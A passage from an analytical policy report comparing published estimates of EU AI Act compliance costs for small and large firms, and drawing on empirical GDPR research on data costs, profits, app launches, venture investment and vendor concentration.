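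Finally, the firm enters the product in the EU database. The Commission's staff estimated that this takes at most two and a half hours, or about €100 of labor, so registration is not a serious barrier to anyone. The staff also calculated that up to 7,425 companies might have to register a system, but this figure leaves out the smallest start-ups because it covers only businesses with at least ten employees.

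### The interviews behind the cost estimates

Most published figures for the cost of a quality management system come from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which estimated the cost of the rules the Commission was about to propose. The Commission paid for the study, and the Brussels think tank CEPS led it.

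The researchers interviewed Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, twice about the quality management system. He described a company with 100 employees that puts one medical device on the EU market. They then showed his figures to experts at a workshop, where six of the 11 who responded considered them the most realistic available.

The study puts the cost for such a company at a one-off €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year. Setting up a quality management system accounts for only €80,100 to €160,100 of the one-off cost. The rest includes outside audits, an information security system and the paperwork for one product. People often quote the full one-off cost as the price of the quality management system alone.

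To adapt the estimate to smaller companies, Renda and colleagues assumed that half of most one-off costs are fixed and half grow with the number of employees, and that yearly costs are entirely fixed. The last column below applies their method to the 50-person recruitment firm but leaves out the cost of outside audits, since the firm can assess itself.

| Cost for a firm with no existing system | 100 employees, outside assessment | 50 employees, self-assessment |
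|---|---|---|
| Setting up the quality management system | €80,100–160,100 | €60,075–120,075 |
| Setting up an information security system | €30,000 | €22,500 |
| Staff training and documents about the system | €4,800 | €3,200 |
| Documents about the product | €10,000–30,000 | €7,500–22,500 |
| Outside audits and review | €68,100–105,150 | None |
| **One-off total** | **€193,000–330,050** | **€93,275–168,275** |
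| Running costs in the first year | €71,400 | €62,400 |
| **First-year total** | **€264,400–401,450** | **€155,675–230,675** |

The running cost is one full-time employee who maintains the system. For a company of five, that would mean hiring a sixth person.

The €32 hourly wage in this calculation is probably too low, since most experts at the workshop thought it did not reflect what AI specialists earn. The study also leaves out legal fees, which ranged from €250 to €1,600 an hour, and any income a company loses while it waits to launch. The cost of improving the software itself is counted separately, and the researchers estimated it at about 17 percent of the investment in an AI system for a company that had previously met none of the requirements. However, the 2026 amendments lighten some duties for smaller firms.

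Bentata and Bouzou's figures of up to €240,000 for a one-person business and €401,000 for one with 100 employees match the formula from Renda and colleagues, which assumes that much of the cost is fixed. The figures make the cost look mostly fixed because of that assumption, and nobody had measured what companies of different sizes actually spent.

### The dispute over €400,000 and €31 billion

In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) estimated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. For a small business, complying could cost up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, part of a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry.

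In September 2021, CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* that the €31 billion probably came from multiplying the study's 17 percent by an upper estimate of all AI investment in Europe. The main duties would apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10 percent of the total. Many companies would test their products for accuracy even without a law, so the full 17 percent would rarely be an extra cost.

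These objections are convincing. If 10 percent of AI investment is high-risk, the €31 billion figure falls to €3.1 billion. The study's own table, which includes the cost of conformity assessments and excludes the cost of what companies would have done anyway, totals about €4.4 billion for 2021 to 2025.

Mueller told Tech Monitor that the 10 percent was arbitrary, because the sectors with high-risk uses make up as much as 35 percent of the European economy. But most AI in those sectors isn't high-risk. A hospital's appointment reminders, for example, aren't in the same category as its diagnostic software. Even if the share were 35 percent, his method would give about €11 billion.

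CEPS was less fair about the €400,000 figure. It wrote that the study's numbers were "actually different" and suggested that Mueller had added €330,000 and €71,400. The study does the same addition and gives a maximum of €401,450 for the first year. Mueller's report was wrong to apply this figure to a small business, which it defined as having up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover, because the figure is for a business with 100 employees. The study's estimate for 50 employees is €216,000 to €319,000.

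Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also wrongly attributed the €400,000 to a business that "deploys" a high-risk system. An employer that only buys the recruitment software doesn't need a quality management system, although the software's price may rise to cover the provider's costs.

### Who already has a quality management system?

CEPS also pointed out that only companies without a quality management system would pay the full amount, and that costs fall for later products. Both points make the rules look more favorable to established companies.

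According to the study, a company that already has a system would still pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and bring one product to market, which is €75,000 to €155,000 less than a newcomer would pay. Each additional product costs €13,000 to €37,500. A company with ten products would therefore pay about €31,000 to €67,000 per product, roughly a fifth of what a company with one product pays.

Mueller similarly told Tech Monitor that if most companies already had these systems, the law would benefit incumbents and create high barriers for new businesses. The Commission replied that it supported helping new companies and had planned measures to do so.

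The Commission's impact assessment left out the cost of a quality management system. Commission staff said that most companies making AI systems already had one and that including it would be "misleading", according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*. This helps explain why the assessment's maximum cost estimate was only about €10,000 for a company following standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for outside checks on some systems.

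The Commission's own study gives reason to doubt this for small firms. Renda and colleagues wrote that SMEs were less likely to have such a system and that the cost might deter new companies from developing high-risk AI. They still expected only a moderate effect on SMEs' survival, and thought that competition among suppliers of compliance services would eventually reduce the difference between small and large firms.

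A maker of medical software probably already has a quality management system because other EU laws require one, while a recruitment-software firm may never have needed one. The effect on competition could therefore differ greatly between industries, even among firms of the same size.

### Old numbers in current arguments

People still use these estimates to argue about the current law, although the estimates predate it. Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, used the €400,000 estimate to argue that compliance would reduce an average SME's profits by 40 percent. He assumed a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10 percent, or €1 million in profit.

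That firm is larger than most SMEs. About 94 percent of SMEs in the EU have fewer than ten employees, and €10 million is the EU's upper limit on turnover for a small enterprise, though a firm above that limit can still qualify by its assets. For a firm with a turnover of €2 million and the same margin, the €400,000 would be twice its annual profit. But most of that sum is a one-off cost. In later years, the study's €71,400 would take about 7 percent of the larger firm's profit, and companies with no high-risk product would pay none of it.

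The 40 percent figure reappeared in March 2026, when Bonefeld-Dahl (2026) wrote in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* that compliance could consume up to 40 percent of a smaller firm's profits. She heads DigitalEurope, a trade association for technology companies, and was arguing for lighter rules on AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The article cites no source for the €31 billion in its headline.

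Bonefeld-Dahl put the initial cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000. She cites the 2021 study for the lower figure, but it is close to that study's highest estimate for a company of that size. The upper figure comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association, another industry group. It consists of €300,000 in annual operating costs, more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Bonefeld-Dahl counts all of this as an initial cost, then gives a maximum of €150,000 a year for later years, which is half the annual operating cost in her own footnote.

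The figures from 2021 may still be about right, but several people repeating them doesn't add independent evidence, since they all trace back to the same two interviews.

### What newer evidence adds

BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists prices. BSI is a British standards and certification company that hopes to become a notified body under the AI Act, so it is advertising its own service.

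| Service | 2021 study | BSI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the quality management system | €1,550 a day | €2,390 a day |
| Review of technical documentation | €3,000 a day | €4,356 a day |
| Length of the documentation review | 1 to 2.5 days | At least 3 days |
| Cost of the documentation review | €3,000–7,500 | At least €13,068 |

The daily rates are about 50 percent higher than the study assumed, and the shortest documentation review costs nearly twice the study's highest estimate. BSI also charges an application fee of at least €6,535 to new clients. These prices suggest that the 2021 study underestimated the cost of outside assessment. The recruitment firm would pay them only if it chose an outside assessment, perhaps because a large employer asked for one before buying.

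BSI discounts its prices by 20 percent for micro businesses, 15 percent for small ones and 10 percent for medium-sized ones. The discounts help, but a company with a hundredth of a competitor's revenue still pays at least 80 percent of the full price for the same number of days.

The Commission's staff wrote in November 2025 that there were "no reliable calculations" of what businesses spent to comply with the AI Act, because most of it did not yet apply. They reused the 2021 impact assessment instead, and in September 2025 surveyed companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. They received 44 responses, almost half from companies with more than 750 employees.

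Companies were asked how much more compliance would cost without technical standards to follow. A fifth of respondents expected it to cost at least 80 percent more. The staff used the answers to calculate an average increase of 34 percent, or €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU. The published percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that only 15 or 30 companies answered. The Commission used the result to argue for its proposal to delay the rules.

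The standards matter because a company that follows one can presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, reports that the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, came out that month and that the others were still in development. Without them, the recruitment firm has to work out for itself what counts as an adequate bias test, which is much easier for a company with its own lawyers and researchers.

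The Commission also consulted a panel of SMEs. About 30 percent were unsure what the law covered or which rules applied to them, while 12 percent mentioned a lack of resources. For many small firms, the immediate problem seems to be finding out what they have to do. Clear guidance could make that easier without changing the law.

ACT, the trade group for small software developers, paid the research company TechnoMetrica to survey more than 1,000 small technology businesses in the EU, the UK and the US. In Europe, 58 percent of AI developers reported that regulation had delayed a launch, compared with 44 percent in the US. The survey covers regulation in general, including privacy and competition law, so it can't isolate the cost of documenting a high-risk system.

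ACT's estimate that these delays cost the average firm up to €322,000 a year appears to contain an error. To calculate the savings a firm loses while it waits for a new AI model, ACT multiplied the firm's operating expenses by the share of firms that save money with AI (85 percent) and by several other factors. It didn't multiply by how much those firms save, which in its survey was a median of 8.9 percent of costs. Including that figure would reduce the estimated loss for a one-year delay from about $313,000 to about $28,000.

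### General-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, can perform many kinds of tasks, and other companies build products on them. The developers of these models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document how they built and tested the model, give certain information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

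The recruitment firm doesn't take on these duties by renting a model, and it may benefit from them. Renda and colleagues warned that companies using other people's models might struggle to supply information about the training data. If a large developer has to provide good documentation for its model, a small firm using it has less to find out for itself, which can make compliance cheaper.

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for these models in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It is separate from the 2026 code on marking and labelling. Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that the first 26 signatories included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as younger European companies such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security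 chapter. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Evidently, not all large developers see the rules as an advantage, though a company can gain from a rule it opposes.

The *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that was arguing for stricter rules, compared the cost of compliance with the cost of building a model. It used the European Parliament's draft of the law, which was more demanding than the other versions under negotiation. The table groups models by the number of calculations used to train them. The compliance costs in euros are derived from the report's separate estimates for evaluation, documentation and quality management.

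| Model | Investment | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ calculations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ calculations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ calculations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The largest model required 33 times as much investment as the smallest, but its compliance cost is less than twice as high. Compliance therefore takes a 19 times larger share of investment for the developer of the smallest model, although the amount is still small compared with the rest of its spending.

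Some of the assumptions make these percentages look small. The investment includes the full price of the computer chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. It also includes €41 million in staff costs for every model, a figure derived from OpenAI's spending. If a smaller developer trained the 10²⁴ model with a tenth of those staff costs, compliance would cost about 3.4 percent of the investment.

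Documentation and quality management make up €360,000 of each model's compliance cost. The Future Society took most of this figure from the 2021 estimate for high-risk systems, so this evidence also comes originally from Cobbaert's interviews. The amount is 0.59 percent of the investment in the smallest model and 0.02 percent of the investment in the largest.

Suppose the recruitment firm spends €1 million developing its software on top of a rented model. Its one-off cost of €93,275 to €168,275 for documentation and quality management is then 9 to 17 percent of its investment. The firm pays less than the model developer in euros but a far larger share of its investment, because it avoids the high cost of training a model but still has to do the paperwork. The Future Society's result therefore supports the view that documentation won't stop anyone from building a large model, but it provides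 little evidence about firms that build applications.

### No market results yet

The high-risk rules do not yet apply, so nobody can compare the number of small providers before and after them or check whether large providers gained customers. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes made in 2026 were more cosmetic than real and mainly delayed the rules. If so, the original cost problem will return when the postponement ends.

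Companies can respond to a law before it applies, however. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production lines kept shutting down at night because animals set off the safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, looked at what the AI Act would require, and abandoned the project. But she doesn't name the company or give its size, and one example from a trade association can't show how often this happens or whether small firms abandon such projects more often than large ones.

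The delay will also complicate later research. Recruitment-software firms have a reason to launch products before the rules begin in December 2027, because the rules largely exempt products already on sale. A rush of launches in 2027 followed by a drop in 2028 could look like a collapse in new business, even if firms had only launched earlier than planned. To tell the difference, researchers would need several years of data, as they already have for the GDPR.

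## What the GDPR did to small and large firms

The GDPR governs how organizations collect, store, use and share personal data, including names, email addresses and the identifiers that websites keep in browser cookies. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It covers every firm in the EU and any foreign firm that targets people there. A firm needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, before it uses personal data. It must also keep the data secure, report breaches, and respond when people ask to see, correct or delete what it holds about them.

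Some GDPR compliance work costs much the same however much data a firm has. Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, give the examples of hiring a data protection officer, who oversees how the firm handles data, and developing a data management system. The costs of answering customers' requests, securing data and paying for breaches grow with the amount of data. The records of processing, which list what data the firm uses and why, are partly a fixed cost, because the firm sets them up once but has to update them whenever it finds a new use for its data.

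The GDPR is the best-measured precedent for the AI Act because it has applied for more than eight years and researchers can measure its effects in data such as app listings, website code and cloud bills. Yun (2024) reviewed 31 empirical studies of the GDPR in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation*. In another review, *Economic research on privacy regulation*, Johnson (2023) concluded that the literature had "largely—though not universally" documented harms to firms. He also warned that suitable control groups are hard to find.

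### The cost of using data

The most detailed cost estimates come from one of the largest cloud-computing providers' monthly records of how much data each customer stored and how much computing it did. Demirer and colleagues compared about 16,300 firms that used only European data centers with about 16,400 that used only American ones. They adjusted for differences in industry and earlier cloud use, and the two groups had followed similar trends until May 2018. By the second year after that, the European firms were storing 26 percent less data and doing 15 percent less computing than the American comparison would predict. Their storage may have grown more slowly rather than shrunk.

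To turn this into a cost, the researchers worked out how much more expensive data would have to become for firms to change their mix of data and computing as much as the European firms did. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily a firm replaces one input with another. If the cost of data rises by a fraction λ and the elasticity is σ, the amount of data per unit of computing changes by a factor of

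(1 + λ)^−σ

Demirer and colleagues concluded that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 20 percent on average, and by less for larger firms. They inferred this from changes in how much data firms used per unit of computing. Firms find it hard to replace data with computing, so this ratio changes little when data becomes more expensive. The researchers estimated elasticities of substitution between 0.34 and 0.44. At 0.4, a 20 percent rise in the cost of data reduces data per unit of computing by about 7 percent.

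| Firms by number of employees | Rise in the cost of data |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 25% |
| Second fifth | 22% |
| Middle fifth | 21% |
| Fourth fifth | 17% |
| Largest fifth | 13% |

The effect on total costs was much smaller, because data accounts for only about 19 percent of firms' combined spending on data and computing. That combined spending is about 12 percent of production costs for software firms, and less in other industries. The researchers estimate that production costs rose 0.47 percent for software firms, 0.15 percent for services and 0.06 percent for manufacturing.

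If those shares are the same for software firms of every size, production costs rose by about 0.56 percent for the smallest fifth and 0.29 percent for the largest. On €1 million of costs, that is €5,600 for the smallest firms and €2,900 for the largest. The increase is almost twice as large for the smallest firms, but few firms would close over a difference of €2,700.

These figures cover only variable costs. The method can't detect fixed costs because they don't change how much data a firm chooses to store. The small software firm's €5,600 therefore leaves out the fixed costs central to the debate, such as its data protection officer and any lawyer it hired to explain the law. The sample also includes only firms that were already steady cloud customers well before May 2018, so it can't show how the GDPR affected start-ups founded later.

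The study adds that variable costs can also favor large firms, which the simple models leave out. For example, a large firm may be able to automate its replies to customers, while a small one answers each by hand.

Surveys do include fixed costs. Demirer and colleagues cite estimates from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for large ones. On those figures, a large firm spends a smaller share of its revenue on compliance than a smaller firm does if its revenue is more than about 41 times as high. But survey results vary widely depending on which firms respond, and the researchers also cite averages of $3 million, $5.5 million and $13.2 million.

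### Profits

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied 276,638 patent-holding firms outside the EU. They compared firms in industries that sold a lot to European consumers with firms in industries that sold little, before and after the GDPR took effect. Across all industries, they found no statistically significant effect on profits or sales. Among the information and communication technology firms most exposed to the European market, profits fell by 2.1 percent, while sales stayed much the same.

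These firms' one-off expenses rose but their ordinary operating expenses did not, and the drop in profits was no longer detectable from 2019. That looks more like the cost of adapting to a new law than a permanent burden. But the sample has only about half as many observations for 2019 as for a typical earlier year, so any lasting effect would be harder to detect.

The result for small firms depends on how size is measured. When Frey and Presidente divided firms by sales, they found no difference between small and large firms. When they used the number of employees, the estimated effect was about two percentage points worse for small firms. When they used total assets, the fall in profits was statistically significant only for small firms. They conclude that the law hurt smaller companies more, but advise caution because their database overrepresents large, old and productive firms. It would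 not include a five-person company without a patent.

An earlier draft, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, January 2022), reported much larger effects. It covered a wider group of firms, including some in the EU.

| | Draft, January 2022 | Published version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Profits, all industries | Down 8% | No detectable effect |
| Sales, all industries | Down 2% | No detectable effect |
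| Profits of technology firms | Small firms: down by almost twice the average; large firms: no detectable effect | Down 2.1% for the most exposed |
| Small firms compared with large ones | Worse for small firms | Depends on the measure of size |

For the published version, the researchers measured exposure using only sales to consumers, left EU firms out of the main analysis and added more controls for industry-wide events. The two sets of numbers are also on different scales, because the draft gives the effect on a firm with average exposure and the published version gives the effect of a standard increase in exposure. Even so, the result for the economy as a whole disappeared when the researchers tightened their method, which makes it weak support for a strong claim. Yun's review, published the same year as the final version, still gives the old 8 percent figure, and Tech Monitor reported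 from an early version that profits fell by 4.6 percent at large IT firms and about 12 percent at small ones.

### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

Profit data exclude firms that closed or were never founded, but app store data offer some evidence about them. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017 and fell by about a third by the end of 2018. After the GDPR took effect, the number of new apps each quarter fell by 47.2 percent.

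Most of the apps that left had few users, so their loss may not have mattered much. Janßen and colleagues were more concerned about the apps that developers never launched. Nobody can reliably tell in advance which apps will succeed, so higher costs can stop successful apps as well as failures. The numbers of new apps that reached 10,000 and 100,000 installations within a year both fell nearly as sharply as the total number of new apps. Using a model of demand, the researchers estimated that the drop in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent, before counting any gain in privacy.

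In *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps*, Kollnig and Binns (2022) objected that Google had removed many of the missing apps. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, and it was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. The number of apps on Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, did not change between the first and second quarters of 2018. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent of revenue on Google's store, so a European law would need a very large effect to drive out a third of the world's Android apps.

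This objection is convincing for the figure on apps that left, but less so for the figure on new apps. Janßen and colleagues also had data on launches in Apple's store, where new entries also fell by about half, and a clean-up by Google can't explain that drop. A worldwide slowdown in app development could still explain it, because there is no group of apps outside the GDPR's reach to rule that out.

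The researchers' survey of 650 German app developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers suggest the GDPR stopped some products, though they don't show that it caused the whole drop. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it probably missed some of those worst affected.

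None of these figures separates small developers from large ones. An app with 50 users could belong to a student or to a bank. Most unpopular apps presumably came from small developers, but the data measure how many products left the market, not how many firms did.

### Investment in start-ups

Venture capital is another place to look for missing entrants. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in EU and American technology start-ups. According to ITIF (2018), which was critical of the GDPR, the paper's first version found 18 percent fewer deals in the EU and a fall of more than 50 percent in the money invested. Those figures cover only the first few months after the GDPR took effect.

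The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, uses deals from the databases Crunchbase and VentureXpert and adds start-ups in the rest of the world to the comparison. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* describes the result as a major reduction in monthly deals within a year of enforcement. According to the paper's abstract, the effect was strongest for start-ups that were newer, worked with data or sold to consumers. It was considerably weaker between the law's passage in 2016 and its enforcement in 2018.

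The pattern across start-ups is the most persuasive evidence, because a general loss of confidence in the European economy would presumably have hurt start-ups that make little use of personal data just as badly. The size of the effect is harder to establish. Comparing European and American start-ups overstates it when investors move money from Europe to America. If an investor takes €10 million from a German start-up and gives it to an American one, European investment falls by €10 million and American investment rises by the same amount, so the comparison shows a gap of €20 million. However, American start-ups with European users have to obey the GDPR too, which makes the effect look smaller.

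Later work supports the idea that some investors turned elsewhere. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from 2014 to 2019, found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018 and favored start-ups closer to home. Deals that Americans joined but European investors led offset part of the decline. A version of the paper by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) reports that Americans also became less likely to lead a group of investors or to fund a start-up alone.

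Established firms that fund new products from their profits don't need venture capital, so a fall in venture investment hurts potential challengers more than incumbents. But none of these studies measured whether incumbents then gained customers in the affected start-ups' markets.

### Which vendors websites kept

The most relevant study of market share covers the companies that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement, hosting and social media buttons. When someone opens a website, their browser contacts these vendors, often passing on an identifier that counts as personal data. Researchers can therefore see which vendors a site uses, which they can rarely do for other business relationships.

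For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using software that made them appear to be in France. At the start, they recorded about 375,000 links between websites and vendors. One week after enforcement began, the number had fallen by 15 percent, and three-quarters of that drop happened within two days of the start of enforcement. Concentration among vendors, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), rose by 17 percent. The changes were largest in advertising.

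| | One week after the GDPR | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of all vendors | Down 15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration, all vendors | Up 17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Use of advertising vendors | Down 24% | Down 6% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | Up 25.3% | Up 6.3% |

Concentration can rise even when the largest vendors lose customers, if smaller vendors lose a larger share of theirs. Suppose 100 websites use Google's tool, 60 use vendor A and 40 use vendor B. The vendors' shares of these 200 links are 50, 30 and 20 percent, which gives an HHI of 3,800. If Google then loses 5 websites, A loses 15 and B loses 10, total links fall by 15 percent, but Google's share rises to 56 percent and the HHI to about 4,135. The researchers found that Google and Facebook accounted for the rise in concentration, but they counted links rather than revenue and had no data on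 prices.

A privacy law could help Google in this market in two obvious ways. Visitors might agree to share data with a company they know and refuse a vendor they have never heard of. Or websites might drop small vendors because a large one offers a better product or seems less likely to get them into legal trouble. If visitors' choices had caused the rise in concentration, it should have been larger on websites that asked for consent. Johnson and colleagues found that the increase did not depend on whether a site asked, so they attribute it to the websites' choices.

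Visitors also had little chance to favor one vendor over another, because many websites contacted vendors before the visitor had answered the consent request, and most made refusing harder than clicking "OK". The study doesn't show whether websites kept Google because it was safer or because it was better.

A study by Peukert and colleagues (2022), summarized by Johnson and colleagues, also found that concentration rose and that Google played a dominant role. It used public data collected from the perspective of an American visitor, to whom the GDPR doesn't apply. Websites evidently changed their vendors for Americans too, which makes the finding more credible but also means American users are a poor comparison group.

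Zhuo and colleagues (2021) found that the GDPR had no effect on the connections between the networks that make up the internet. This is consistent with the other results, because these vendors account for only a modest part of internet traffic, but it suggests that the effect was confined to certain markets.

*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) predicts that companies with direct relationships with consumers have an advantage over third-party advertising firms, which fits the advertising results. Google and Facebook have billions of users. A large advertising company without those relationships would not have the same advantage, so size may be only part of the explanation.

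Small websites may also have lost more of their audience than large ones. Yun describes a study of more than 6,000 sites in which visits fell by 10 to 21 percent at smaller sites and by 2 to 9 percent at more popular ones. In another study from his review, transactions increased six times as much at larger retail sites as at smaller ones after the GDPR. Frey and Presidente caution that online measurements can be biased after a privacy law, because some people refuse to let websites record them. Recorded visits can therefore fall even if actual visits do not.

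### Why the effect faded

Sellers of privacy tools were the only category of vendor that did not lose websites after the deadline. Johnson and colleagues found that less than 2 percent of the rebound was explained by website owners buying those tools, feeling safer and bringing their other vendors back.

The use of web vendors had been growing for more than a decade, so some of the recovery was probably ordinary growth. If use would have grown by 10 percent over the rest of 2018 without the GDPR, a return to May's level would still be about 9 percent below the level without the law. The researchers had no unaffected group of websites for comparison, so they trust their one-week figures more than their year-end figures.

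Weak enforcement is the other likely reason. European regulators imposed no fines in this industry until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. In a survey that Johnson and colleagues cite, 21 of 30 national authorities said they didn't have enough staff, money or technical resources. Websites may have dropped vendors in May 2018 because they feared fines, then taken them back when none came. Advertising, where the effect lasted, was the category regulators examined most closely.

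Apps seem to have changed even less. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) analyzed nearly two million Android apps and found only limited change in how many contained third-party trackers. The ability to track people remained concentrated in a few large companies. The GDPR studies therefore measure the effects of a law that many firms only partly obeyed, and strict enforcement might have affected both small and large firms more.

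The GDPR's effect on competition also depends on whether small firms comply as often as large ones. In *Unlocking growth*, Decarolis and Firullo (2025) reviewed the research and interviewed experts from firms of different sizes. They report that many SMEs did not comply and faced less oversight, which left larger competitors to bear the full cost. If so, the GDPR could put large firms at a disadvantage in some markets, even though compliance costs them a smaller share of their revenue.

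Amazon funded this work, as the paper acknowledges, and promotes its findings on a page about European policy. The claim that small firms escape the rules while large ones bear the compliance costs is convenient for a company of Amazon's size. It also rests on interviews, which can't show how common the problem is. The cloud data give some reason to doubt it, since the smallest firms had the largest implied rise in the cost of data, which one wouldn't expect if they had ignored the law. Regulators also pursue small firms at least occasionally. Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 published fines, a quarter of which were for less than €2,000 and fell on small businesses.

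Another of Decarolis and Firullo's findings less obviously serves Amazon's interest. The experts said the largest and most persistent expense was working out what the law meant in practice, not buying technology. SMEs told the European Commission much the same about the AI Act.

### How far the AI rules resemble the GDPR

The AI Act resembles the GDPR in its reach and fixed costs, but differs in several features that shaped the GDPR's results.

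| | GDPR | AI Act: marking and labelling | AI Act: high-risk documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for partners | A website can be liable for how its vendors handle visitors' data | Providers are responsible for marks, including those a supplier adds; deployers are responsible for labels | Providers are responsible for the product, but the business that uses it has some duties too |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; for SMEs, whichever is lower | The same |
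| Relief for small firms | Limited | None from the duty to mark | Some lighter duties |
| Effect on a key input | Makes personal data more expensive to use | None on data, computing power or models | Requires checks on training data |

#### Liability for partners

Websites dropped small vendors partly because a website could be liable for its vendor's mistakes. A magazine that buys images from a five-person start-up has to label any deepfake it publishes, but the start-up is responsible for the watermark. The magazine therefore has little legal reason to switch to Google, so the 17 percent rise in concentration is a poor guide to how watermarking rules will affect the market for image generators.

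The risk is greater for recruitment software. An employer that uses a high-risk system has its own duties, such as making sure a person oversees the system, and depends on the provider's documentation to carry them out. An employer that can't judge that documentation may choose a well-known supplier for the same reason that a website kept Google. A start-up choosing a company's model to build on faces a similar decision, because it relies on that company's marks.

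#### Fines on worldwide turnover

Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more vendors than websites with a large share. They suggest that this may be because the GDPR bases maximum fines on worldwide revenue. A publisher with worldwide revenue of €1 billion, of which €50 million comes from the EU, faces a maximum fine of €40 million, or 80 percent of its European revenue, so it has a strong reason to be careful in Europe or to leave.

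The AI Act creates the same incentive for large foreign companies but is much milder for small ones. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million could in principle face a GDPR fine of €20 million, while its maximum fine for failing to mark AI output is €30,000. Fear of a ruinous fine led some app developers to withdraw products they considered too risky under the GDPR, but it should affect small firms' decisions less under the AI Act.

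#### Relief for small firms

As it stood in 2018, the GDPR excused organizations with fewer than 250 employees from keeping records of processing, but only if they used personal data occasionally and in ways that posed little risk. A small online shop that kept a customer list would rarely qualify. The GDPR results therefore show roughly what happens when small firms have most of the same duties as large ones.

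That makes them more relevant to marking than to high-risk documentation, for which small firms receive some relief. Decarolis and Firullo also report that firms made little use of the GDPR's certification schemes and codes of conduct, which were supposed to make compliance easier. By contrast, many small firms have already signed the EU's code on marking and labelling. If the code answers their questions about what the law requires, it could remove some of the compliance costs that firms still faced under the GDPR.

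#### Effect on a key input

The GDPR made personal data more expensive to collect and use, which for an advertising company is close to a tax on its raw material. Many of the results depend on that increase. European firms stored less data, investors avoided start-ups that worked with data, and concentration rose mostly among vendors that used personal data. Marking AI outputs has no comparable effect, because a start-up that sells an image generator can use the same model, training data and computing power as before, and adds a step at the end. The 20 percent rise in the cost of data and the fall in venture investment should therefore not carry over to marking rules.

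Labelling could still reduce revenue, as the Kickstarter and Steam evidence suggests, but by changing what buyers want rather than what producers can use. Buyers can also see a label, whereas they can't see most GDPR compliance. Yun cites research on German samples that found no increase after the GDPR in trust in companies that collect data. That finding doesn't show whether a visible AI label would help an unknown but honest seller.

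The documentation rules for high-risk systems are closer to the GDPR, because the recruitment firm has to check its training data and may have to find better data. But the firm pays for this per product rather than per customer file, so its costs should be more like the fixed costs that the cloud study leaves out.

#### When to look for an effect

The timing of the GDPR's effects is probably a better guide to the AI Act than their size. Firms had two years to prepare, but most of the change in website vendors came within two days of the deadline, and investment fell mainly after enforcement began, though app launches started to fall earlier. Much of the measured effect on websites and profits then faded within about a year. A study comparing 2025 with 2028 could therefore miss a sharp but temporary shock from the marking rules, and a study of only the first weeks after 2 December 2026 could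 make such a shock look permanent.

Enforcement will affect both results. If national authorities are slow to check for watermarks, a start-up that omits them will avoid a cost that its compliant competitors bear. The GDPR also created a market for firms that sell compliance services. The number of websites using privacy-related vendors more than doubled during 2018, even as advertising vendors lost customers.

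## Who supplies the compliance tools and writes the standards

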